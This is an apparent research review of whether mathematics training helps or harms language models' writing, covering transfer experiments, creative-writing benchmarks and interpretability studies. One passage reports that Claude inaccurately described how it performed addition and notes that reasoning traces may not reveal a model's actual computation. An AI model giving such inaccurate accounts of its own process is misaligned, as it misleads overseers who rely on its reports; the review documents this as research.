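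The models may be missing instructions that they can still follow. When Fu and colleagues repeated the requirements at the end of the reasoning trace, just before the answer, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, met all of them on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, but solved only 63.8% of the problems, down from 70.0%. The researchers think that a long trace puts too much text between the request and the answer. If so, pressure to be brief could make a model follow instructions better while also making its sentences denser. In the experiment with different length limits, only the tightest limit raised compliance.

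Tests on tasks other than mathematics give mixed results. After Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on mathematics, both scored lower on IFEval. But Karouzos and colleagues found that the mathematics-only version of Olmo scored slightly higher than its base model, 47.7% against 44.7%.

*ReasonIF* (2025) reports a much larger gap, with models following 57.3% of instructions in their final answers but only 15.6% in their reasoning traces. The paper doesn't identify a cause in training. The gap also matters little for prose, since people mostly read the final answer.

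### Variety in stories

Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of strategies a model uses on problems with right answers, and it might also narrow the range of stories it writes. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues had several versions of Olmo each write 16 stories per prompt. They measured how far apart the stories were in meaning and estimated how many of the 16 were effectively different. GPT-4.1-mini also judged each version's stories against the base model's.

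| Version | Training after the base model | Distance between stories | Effectively different stories out of 16 | Judge preferred it to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0.540 | 6.9 | – |
| RL-Zero-Math | Reinforcement learning on mathematics only | 0.543 | 7.0 | 49.9% |
| Think | Imitating reasoning models, then preference training and reinforcement learning | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
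| Instruct | Further training of an early Think on broader examples, then preference training and reinforcement learning | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97.3% |

This comparison does isolate mathematics training, and it shows no loss of variety. The judge also rated the stories no better or worse. Most of Think's loss of variety came when it was trained to imitate the two reasoning models, before any reinforcement learning. The reasoning trace wasn't the main cause either, since having Think write stories without one raised the distance only to 0.245.

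However, the mathematics training was a weak test of whether such training makes stories better or worse, because it barely improved the model's mathematics and so was unlikely to change its stories much. On school problems, the share solved in one attempt rose from 56% to 61%, and on algebra it fell from 50% to 49%.

The results for Think and Instruct also suggest that losing variety is not always harmful. Someone who asks for one bedtime story may welcome the more polished version, but a teacher who asks for 30 different stories would immediately notice how similar they are.

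### Neglect, style and other explanations

Prose could also suffer because developers neglect it, as Sam Altman suggested OpenAI had done with GPT-5.2. Bhaskar and colleagues trained models to reason about general requests, and these beat mathematics-trained models by 10 to 25 points on chat and writing tests. That result would also fit neglect. If neglect is the problem, adding a reward for good writing should improve prose without making the model worse at mathematics.

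Two recent methods suggest that rewards for writing quality can work. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a checker rewards correct answers while a second program, trained to recognise human examples, rewards answers that resemble them. Across three subjects, models trained this way improved in accuracy as much as models trained only on correctness, while matching human style better and giving more varied answers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains models directly on criteria for good writing. Human evaluators preferred its results in 70.5% of comparisons, and the training preserved the variety of the model's output. These results do not explain why existing models write as they do, but they weaken the claim that reinforcement learning must damage prose.

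What counts as damage also depends on the reader. A programmer who wants to know what changed in a file may prefer a dense sentence to a friendly paragraph, and specialists often write densely for one another. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. Since 2021, their language has become harder to read, with phrases such as "user interface adaptation" replacing "adaptation of the user interface". Language models may have contributed, but the conference also removed its page limits that year. A style that suits specialists could be a poor choice for a letter to a school principal, one of the essay tasks that Clark and colleagues set.

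Reasoning could also improve the planning or accuracy of a text while its sentences get harder to read. *R2-Write* (2026) compares reasoning models with versions that answer directly, and finds that reasoning raises scores on two writing benchmarks, though by much less than it raises mathematics scores. This fits the idea that reasoning helps some parts of writing more than others, but the overall scores can't show which parts. The comparison also measures the effect of reasoning before writing, not the effect of training on mathematics.

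### Prose in late 2026

The newest evidence suggests that models' writing can become easier to read from one generation to the next. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 measures of reading difficulty across chat, coding and essays. In eight of these comparisons, the two models' margins of error didn't overlap.

A separate study by Graphite, a marketing agency, supports the same conclusion. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that the agency compared articles by people and ten models on 9,974 topics. On a measure of how far a model's overall use of words differs from people's, Opus 5 scored 0.064 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.052, which is 19% lower. Opus 5.5 still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as human writers did. Using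 words more as people do doesn't necessarily make an article clearer, so this study is weaker evidence about difficulty than the one by Clark and colleagues.

Anthropic probably didn't cut back on mathematics and code training to make Opus 5.5, since companies compete hard on both skills. If so, heavy technical training doesn't have to make each new model harder to read than the last. But neither study shows what Anthropic changed, and training on writing could have improved the prose enough to offset continuing harm from the technical training.

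## Does training on mathematics alone improve writing? The controlled experiments

Since 2025, several groups have trained copies of models only on mathematics and compared them with the originals. They used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current models. Most of their tests measured reasoning, and only a few results concern prose.

### One model, trained in two ways

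Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began by comparing more than 20 public reasoning models with the models their developers started from. They tested them on mathematics, other kinds of reasoning, and four tests that they call non-reasoning. Among the models they list results for, all nine that learned by imitating worked solutions got worse on average at the non-reasoning tests, while five of the six that learned by reinforcement learning got better.

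The two groups started from different kinds of models, though. Seven of the nine imitation models began as chat models, which already handled ordinary requests well and so could get much worse. All six reinforcement-learning models began as base models, which could improve a good deal just by learning to answer requests. Some developers had also trained on more than mathematics.

Huan and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. One learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The other two imitated correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, one with its long reasoning traces and one without.

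| Test | Base model | Imitation, with traces | Imitation, without traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
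| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

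Reinforcement learning improved every score. Both kinds of imitation lowered all four non-reasoning scores (the last four rows). None of those four is a writing test. The closest is IFEval, where reinforcement learning added only 0.8 points.

### The Transferability Index

To summarise such results in one number, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each test, they calculate the relative gain:

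(score after training − score before) ÷ score before

They average these gains within each group of tests. The index is the average for the other group divided by the average for mathematics, as a percentage. An index of 100% would mean the other scores rose by the same proportion as the mathematics scores, and a negative index means the other scores fell.

For the reinforcement-learning version, the four relative gains in mathematics are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, which average 1.759. The gains on the non-reasoning tests are 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, which average 0.516. Dividing 0.516 by 1.759 gives an index of 29.3%.

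Most of that comes from a single test, CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. This is a relative gain of 182%, largely because the base model had done so badly. Without CoQA, the index is about 4.6%.

The same thing happens with the other reasoning tests, where the base model scored only 10.7 on planning. Reinforcement learning has an index of about 84% across the four tests (the paper prints 79.6%), but only 15% without the planning test. By the same calculation, imitation with traces has an index of about 86%, and roughly zero without the planning test. The one unusually low starting score therefore hides most of the difference between the two methods. The paper also prints an average of 60.0 for the four reinforcement learning scores, which actually average 51.0.

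The index is also misleading when mathematics barely improves, because it then divides by a number close to zero, so the original scores are a better guide. Imitation without traces has a non-reasoning index of −250%, compared with −41% for imitation with traces, but the version with traces lost more points. The average on the four tests fell from 45.7 to 21.1 with traces and to 29.0 without them.

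### Lost ability or the wrong format?

Huan and colleagues treat the drops in score after imitation training as forgetting, but some of them probably come from answers in the wrong format. In HaluEval, a model has to say whether a text contains invented facts, so guessing yes or no should be right about half the time. The model scored 2.3%, which suggests that it usually failed to give an answer the scoring program could recognise.

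Results from the ordinary chat version of Qwen3-14B, which Huan and colleagues tested for comparison, support the same explanation. This model can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and turning the trace on lowered its score from 44.1 to 2.6 on CoQA, from 90.5 to 42.9 on IFEval and from 70.7 to 5.5 on HaluEval. The model's weights were the same in both modes, so forgetting can't explain the drop. The scores with the trace on are close to those of the version trained to imitate reasoning traces. But the version trained to imitate solutions without traces also did badly, and its losses are harder to explain this way.

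Huan and colleagues publish one pair of answers that is close to ordinary prose. The prompt asked for an email to a boss resigning from a job, with some fussy formatting instructions. The reinforcement-learning version wrote a polite, conventional email. The imitation version produced thousands of tokens about what the instructions meant and never wrote the email. A user would consider that a serious failure, even if the model could still write one. But the paper doesn't show what the base model would have written, so the successful email isn't evidence that mathematics training improved anything.

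### Why on-policy training changes a model less

Huan and colleagues also measured how much training had changed the models' choice of words. Each trained version wrote an answer, and the researchers checked how highly the base model ranked each token at that point. On average, a token's rank differed by 0.98 places after reinforcement learning and by 10.6 after imitation without traces. In the resignation email, the rank changed for 14 tokens after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation. Many of the 158 were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which belong in a reasoning trace rather than an email.

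The researchers first attributed this difference to reinforcement learning. After further experiments, they refined this explanation in the later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, published at ICML 2026. The difference depends on whether training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just produced. On-policy training showed the benefit whether the training signal came from reinforcement learning or supervised learning.

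Imitating a teacher can change a model more than training on its own correct answers does. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem by algebra 40% of the time and by a table of values 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. Training it on its own correct answers removes the wrong answers and keeps the two methods in the same proportion. Training it to imitate a teacher that always uses a table also removes the algebra.

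| Answer (invented figures) | Base model | Trained on its own correct answers | Trained to imitate the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Table of values | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Wrong | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance from base model | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

The last row is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. To calculate it, one multiplies each new probability by the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then adds up the results. Both trained models are always right, but the imitator has moved more than three times as far from the base model. No model that always answers correctly can be closer to it than the one that keeps the old proportions.

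The real measurements fit this account. On IFEval's requests, which are unrelated to mathematics, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation without traces.

This explains why a model's writing might not get worse after mathematics training, but not why it would get better. If the training barely changes how the model responds to a request for an essay, the model will write roughly the same essay as before. An improvement needs a separate cause, such as a habit of planning that carries over from mathematics.

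The claim that reinforcement learning "changes less" is also true only of the model's output. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that about 98% of the parameters had changed in every version of the same 14-billion-parameter models. The total size of the changes was almost identical, at 29,134 after reinforcement learning and 29,034 after imitation with traces. These figures need some caution, because the paper reports 1.44 billion changed parameters, and 98% of a model this size would be about ten times that.

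Bai and colleagues then tested which of five skills had changed: calculating, listing every possible case, following a process step by step, recalling facts, and finding errors. Reinforcement learning on mathematics left the models with a fairly even set of skills, while imitation had more erratic effects. In a 4-billion-parameter model, imitation roughly tripled the score for finding errors in mathematics, but the scores for listing cases and following a process fell below the base model's.

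Neither method improved performance much on non-reasoning tasks. This result bears on writing because some of those tasks resemble writing assignments, such as a script about how sound conveys mood in a mobile game. But Bai and colleagues scored accuracy, which doesn't measure whether a script is good.

### Which other abilities gain from mathematics

Other experiments with reinforcement learning found less transfer than Huan and colleagues did. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 16 benchmarks in three areas: mathematics, code, and questions that require knowledge of subjects such as law, medicine and finance. They first compared 18 public models with the models they were trained from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the areas a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. A few extreme models strongly affected these averages, including one that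 gained 30 points in its own area and lost 23 outside it.

In a more informative controlled experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or the knowledge subjects. The mathematics version gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 points on the other two areas combined. It got better at code, so the loss came from the knowledge questions. The gap between mathematics and the other areas widened as training continued, then levelled off.

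A different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, did better, with statistically significant gains of 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 points outside mathematics. As with Qwen and Gemma, the effect of mathematics training depended on the starting model.

Huan and colleagues may also have seen gains everywhere because they started from a base model that had never learned to answer requests. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it had less to gain from learning how to give an answer. Its results are therefore probably closer to the effect of mathematics itself.

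Transfer also depends on the kind of task being tested. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and tables. They trained 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter base models on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the model trained on a different subject, but scores in logic, simulation and tables improved much only when the model trained on that same subject. Training on harder problems improved scores in the trained subject but reduced transfer to others.

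The GURU researchers tried to separate transfer from learning the required format. They trained until accuracy stopped rising and found similar patterns in both model sizes. But they kept the version of each model with the best average score across the test tasks, which may make transfer look slightly stronger than it was.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a 4-billion-parameter base model. Training on any of four subjects raised the model's MATH500 score by about 20 points, with mathematics raising it most and puzzles least. Training on other subjects improved science scores somewhat but hardly changed logic and puzzle scores.

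Mathematics therefore seems unusually easy to improve, at least in base models. Training on almost any checkable task helps it, so transfer may not work equally well in the other direction, from mathematics to other skills.

The GURU researchers think the subjects in which models improved easily are the ones most common in pretraining data. If they are right, writing prose should be among the easiest abilities to improve, since most pretraining text is prose. But pretraining data presumably also includes a lot about law and medicine, and performance on questions about those subjects got worse in the controlled experiment by Hu and colleagues. Neither team tested writing, so the prediction for prose is a guess.

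### Short solutions and long ones

The form of the solutions can matter as much as their subject. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of training on mathematics. The researchers used public models and models they trained themselves, and tested each against a similar model without the mathematical training stage.

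| Training | Models | General reasoning tests that improved |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on mathematical text | DeepSeekMath; Rho-Math | 6 of 8; 4 of 8 |
| Imitating answers to mathematics and science questions | MAmmoTH2 | 4 of 8 |
| Imitating short solutions | Two trained by the researchers | 2 of 8 for each |
| Imitating long solutions | LIMO; s1.1 | 6 of 6; 5 of 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | Four versions of Qwen2.5 | 3 or 4 of 4 |

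The rows involve different tests and starting models, so the counts aren't a strict ranking. The paper's text also overcounts the declines for short solutions, listing seven tests for one model and eight for the other, when the published scores show six for each.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of solution length. The model s1.1 had learned from 1,000 long solutions, nearly all in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten them to about 419 tokens on average, then trained the same starting model on the short versions. Training on the short solutions lowered the model's scores on five of the six general tests, whereas training on the long ones had raised its scores on five.

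Training on long solutions also made the models write longer answers on other subjects. LIMO was trained on only 817 mathematics examples, yet its answers to a set of logic questions grew from an average of 414 tokens to 2,303, and its accuracy on them rose from 65.4% to 73.1%. This is good evidence that training on one kind of reasoning can improve another, and it fits the view that mathematics training brings out a general habit, in this case working on a problem for longer.

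LIMO's results also complicate the claim that imitation causes forgetting. In tests by Huan and colleagues, LIMO lost only a few points on each non-reasoning test, perhaps because its training was short. But a small amount of training can still lower scores sharply. In the same tests, s1.1 scored 52.8 on IFEval, compared with 79.1 for its starting model.

The two teams report opposite results for what seems to be the same model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues found that its score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose from 39.4 to 51.0, while Huan and colleagues found that it fell from 37.5 to 29.3. Differences in prompts and settings can apparently turn a large improvement into a large decline.

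### Creative writing after mathematics training

The experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues are the most relevant to this question because they include the Creative Writing v3 benchmark. GPT-4.1, rather than human readers, judged the models' story chapters and gave each model a score from 0 to 100.

Their main purpose was to test a new method, in which they trained models to write a reasoning trace before answering everyday requests and a reward model scored the answers. They report that these models scored 10 to 25 points higher than mathematics-trained models, but not every comparison fits that range. The closest pair differed by only 5 points on average, and on creative writing alone, the mathematics-trained model OpenThinker2-7B outscored one of the new models, 68.4 to 65.7.

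Whether mathematics training made a model's writing worse can be judged only by comparing the model with itself before the training, not with another model that beat it. Two of the mathematics-trained models allow this comparison, and both had improved. The table also shows scores on WildBench, a test of everyday chat scored from −100 (much worse than GPT-4's answers) to 100 (much better).

| Model | Training | WildBench | Creative writing |
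|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base model | −65.8 | 39.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | The base model, with reinforcement learning on mathematics | 4.9 | 53.2 |
| Everyday version, without traces | The base model, with reinforcement learning on everyday requests | 13.4 | 50.7 |
| Everyday version, with traces | The same, but reasoning before it answers | 22.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The developer's own chat training | 22.2 | 49.8 |
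| OpenThinker2-7B | The chat model, after imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8 | 68.4 |

SimpleRL-Zoo is the most interesting of these models because it was trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, with no stronger writer to imitate. It scores 14 points higher than the base model on creative writing. When prompted for a reasoning trace, the base model scored 36.7, which makes the gain 16.5 points.

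The simplest explanation is that the model learned to answer requests. A WildBench score of −65.8 means the base model was close to useless as a chat assistant. Training the same base model on everyday requests improved its creative writing about as much as training on mathematics did. The amounts of training weren't matched, but this is the closest available comparison to a proper control. If two different subjects produce almost the same gain, the cause is probably something they share, such as practice at completing a response, rather than mathematics.

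That explanation fits OpenThinker2-7B less well. It started from a chat model that already answered properly, and its creative writing score rose by 18.6 points even though its WildBench score fell. But it learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained on creative writing, so it may have picked up some of R1's style. Its training examples may also have included more than mathematics.

The mathematics-only version of Olmo and DeepSeek-R1 after a similar stage of training also showed little sign of better prose. Together, these results suggest that mathematics training can make a base model much more usable, but they give no good reason to expect it to improve the writing of a model that already answers well.

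Most of the models trained on everyday requests first imitated about 6,000 answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, so their high scores should not count as evidence for reasoning either. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, imitation raised the creative-writing score from 55.0 to 78.7, and reinforcement learning then added only 5.6 points. For the Qwen base model, reinforcement learning after imitation lowered the score from 69.5 to 65.7.

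### Whether reasoning before writing helps

If mathematics training improves writing by teaching a model to think first, then thinking first should improve writing. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by training models in pairs, in the same way except that one wrote a reasoning trace before answering and the other did not.

| Starting model | Creative writing without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
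| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6 | 75.6 |

The four models gained 1.3 points on average, and one of them got worse. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of everyday requests, they gained almost 8 points on average. The result depended on the quality of the reward model. With a weaker one, the Llama base model scored 63.3 on creative writing with a trace and 71.2 without.

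Reasoning may help more when the model has learned how to reason about writing. Bhaskar and colleagues compared their best model's reasoning traces before and after reinforcement learning. Before, the model tended to outline sections and subsections and work through a checklist. Afterwards, it was more likely to list the constraints, group ideas into themes, and go back to improve earlier parts of the plan. Careful writers do similar things, but the model learned to do them while a reward model scored its answers to everyday requests. Training with a program that checks mathematical answers wouldn't necessarily produce the same habits.

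The choice of requests also mattered. When the researchers replaced the conversational requests with a random sample from a broader collection, the Llama base model's creative-writing score after training fell from 80.9 to 76.4, and its average on three chat tests from 35.4 to 25.5. They attribute this partly to the large number of mathematics problems in that collection.

### From writing to mathematics

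Training on writing could also make a model better at mathematics. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give more creative and varied answers, then trained both that model and an ordinary version with the same reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems.

| Model | MATH | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 37.4% | 43.2% |
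| Ordinary version, after reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 43.8% |
| Creative version, after reinforcement learning | 45.9% | 47.8% |

The creative tuning didn't reliably improve mathematics by itself, but it seems to have made the later training more effective. This may be because reinforcement learning needs a mixture of right and wrong answers to each problem, and a model that tries more varied approaches should produce that mixture more often. If so, the creative version gained from its variety rather than from any skill with prose.

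Training on everyday requests had mixed effects on mathematics in the experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate Gemini's answers, without reasoning traces, cut its score on 500 mathematics problems from 74.6% to 54.0%. Reinforcement learning on everyday requests then raised it only to 65.8%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 45.2% to 28.8% after the same imitation training, but reinforcement learning raised it to 50.6%, above its original score. The reward model had scored only Llama's replies to everyday requests, so the recovery is a case of transfer from conversation to mathematics, though part of it may have just reversed the damage done by the imitation training.

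## Is the same machinery at work inside the model? The evidence from interpretability

Testing a model before and after mathematics training shows which abilities changed, but not why. If solving a maths problem and writing an essay use some of the same parts of the model, training that strengthens those parts could improve both. Otherwise, any improvement in essays needs another explanation, such as the model having learned to give tidier answers.

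Interpretability researchers study how models compute their answers, so they can look directly for parts that different skills share. They have found good examples of models using the same mechanism for very different kinds of text, but none of these examples links mathematics training to better prose.

### How researchers trace a computation

A language model contains layers of simple units called neurons, whose activity varies from token to token. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. Researchers therefore often look for features, which are patterns of activity that each represent a recognisable concept or operation, such as "Texas" or "add a number ending in 9".

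Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a method that Anthropic published in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*:

1. They trained a second network to imitate the layers of Claude that process each token separately. This replacement has 30 million features, and only a few are active at a time.
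2. They gave Claude a prompt, noted which features were active, and labelled each one by reading other passages that activate it.
3. They estimated how strongly each feature affected later features and the answer, then drew the strongest connections as a diagram called an attribution graph.
4. They changed some of the features in the original Claude and checked whether its answer changed as the graph predicted.

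For example, Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph showed both a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a longer one through "Texas". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

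Changing the "Texas" features makes Claude name the capital of a different state, which shows that its answer depends on them. Without this intervention, the evidence would only be correlational, because the features might be active whenever a text mentions Dallas and have no effect on the answer. The intervention doesn't show that they are the only cause, or that "Texas" is a complete description of what they do.

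### Addition outside arithmetic

The best evidence that mathematics and ordinary text share machinery comes from addition. When Claude adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and this feature leads to an answer ending in 5, so the two paths together give 95.

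Lindsey and colleagues found the same "6 + 9" feature active in many texts that aren't arithmetic problems. One was a table of astronomical measurements that each lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The latest one had started at minute 6, and Claude predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and Claude predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", Claude predicted 1998 instead.

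This is clear evidence that Claude uses the same arithmetic feature in several settings, including some where the reader might not notice any arithmetic. Training that improved this feature would plausibly improve citations too, since a citation needs a correct number. But most of what makes an essay good has nothing to do with addition. The result also doesn't show where the feature came from. Claude might have learned it from arithmetic exercises, or from the tables and citations in its pretraining data.

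Claude described its own method incorrectly. When asked how it got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn at school. But the features involved were the same as before, with no sign that it had followed this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately.

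This is a reason to be cautious about studies that infer a model's habits from its reasoning traces. A model that writes "let me check" more often after mathematics training may still reach its answers in the same way as before. Traces may also reveal less as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

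### Concepts shared between languages

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses many of the same features in different languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three, features for "small" and "opposite" led to features for "large", while other features tracked the language and selected the right word. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. Only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs of the model's computation, so the computations were similar but not identical.

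The interventions support this account. The researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and Claude then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. They had to make the new features six times as active as in the English prompt, and an intervention like this can push a model into a state it would never reach by itself.

To measure how common this sharing is, they compared paragraphs with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If each version activated 30 features and 15 were active in both, the overlap would be 15 ÷ 45, or one third. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low in the first and last layers, where the model processes particular words. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

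These results make it more plausible that a model could share machinery between mathematics and prose, especially if larger models share more. But a proof and a short story have very little in common, unlike a paragraph and its translation, which have the same meaning. Overlap was also low in the last layers. If the machinery for choosing words is shared least, style may be among the last things to benefit from skills learned elsewhere. This is only an analogy, since the study did not compare styles.

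### Planning a rhyme

Planning is one of the abilities most likely to help with both mathematics and writing, and Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude plans ahead when it writes rhyming verse. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected it to write most of that line before looking for a rhyme.

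When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, Claude usually wrote a line that ended in "habit". Suppressing them at any other position had no effect. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. When the target was "rabbit", features for comparisons became active and Claude wrote "like", which suits an animal better than a habit.

They also inserted a planned word, either "rabbit" or "green", into 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with it 70% of the time. In one poem, the first line ended in "light", and Claude's original second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

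This mechanism for composing text resembles something models do in mathematics. In another experiment, Claude was given a suggested answer to a calculation and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues describe both cases as working backwards from a goal, which is one of the four habits that Gandhi and colleagues looked for in puzzle solving. If the same features directed the process in both cases, mathematics training could plausibly make a model better at planning its sentences. But different features can produce similar behaviour, just as carrying digits and Claude's method of addition give the same answer. Planning one rhyme is also a much smaller task than planning an essay.

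### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and even those accounts capture only a small part of what the model was doing. In poems, they found features for planned words about half the time. In the other cases, Claude may not have planned, or the replacement network may have missed the relevant features.

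The method does not explain the behaviour of the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. It copies that behaviour from the original model. In the French version of the "small" prompt, one of the most important steps seemed to happen in these layers. This gap could matter a lot for prose, because keeping a story consistent depends on finding details mentioned earlier.

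The method can also miss shared machinery. The replacement network sometimes represents one mechanism with several features, so two prompts may appear to use different features when the model is doing the same computation for both. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of sharing they find as a minimum. Finding no shared features between a proof and an essay wouldn't be strong evidence that the model uses separate machinery for them.

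In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made a model's internal activity easier to examine by training one copy of the model to describe that activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Such a tool could describe what a model is representing as it starts an essay, but the description alone wouldn't show which parts of that activity affect the essay.

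Two of the largest interpretability teams have scaled back their aim of explaining models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, towards research that should help with AI safety within 18 months. Explaining why mathematics might improve essays isn't an obvious priority for either team, although Lindsey's team still does basic research on how models generalise.

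### Grouping problems by method

Circuit tracing explains one prompt at a time. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) uses a much coarser measurement to study how a model organises thousands of problems. It tests whether a model treats problems as similar because they share a topic, such as geometry, or a method, such as listing every possible case.

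The researchers, mostly at Clemson University, had eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters solve 3,800 mathematics problems from five collections. They then fed each solution back through the model that had written it. For each part of the model, they recorded the average activity and an estimate of how much that part mattered for producing the solution. A program grouped solutions with similar measurements, without any information about their topics. It did this separately for each model and collection, producing 225 groups in total.

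The groups mostly didn't match the topics. In the two collections of competition problems, only one of the 86 groups drew more than 70% of its solutions from a single topic. When the researchers grouped the same solutions by wording instead, one topic dominated about 82% of all groups. So the measurements of internal activity captured something that the wording didn't.

Two models judged whether the solutions in each group shared a method, based on five typical solutions per group. Claude Opus 4.7 found a specific shared method in 82% of groups and GPT-5.4 in 77%. For random sets of solutions from the same collections, the figures were 6% and 11%. No people checked the models' judgments.

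Finally, the researchers asked the models to solve 50 problems by different methods, and reworded the problems without asking for a particular method. Changing the method often moved a solution to a different group, while rewording usually didn't. This test is less conclusive than it looks because the two results were counted differently. A problem counted as changed if any two of its requested methods fell into different groups, whereas each reworded problem counted separately. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often a problem with three requested methods would count as changed if requesting a method moved a solution no more often than rewording did.

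| Model | Reworded problems that changed group | Problems whose methods fell into different groups | Most to expect from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28% | 64% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16% | 64% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28% | 78% | 63% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 18% | 94% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 52% | 96% | 89% |

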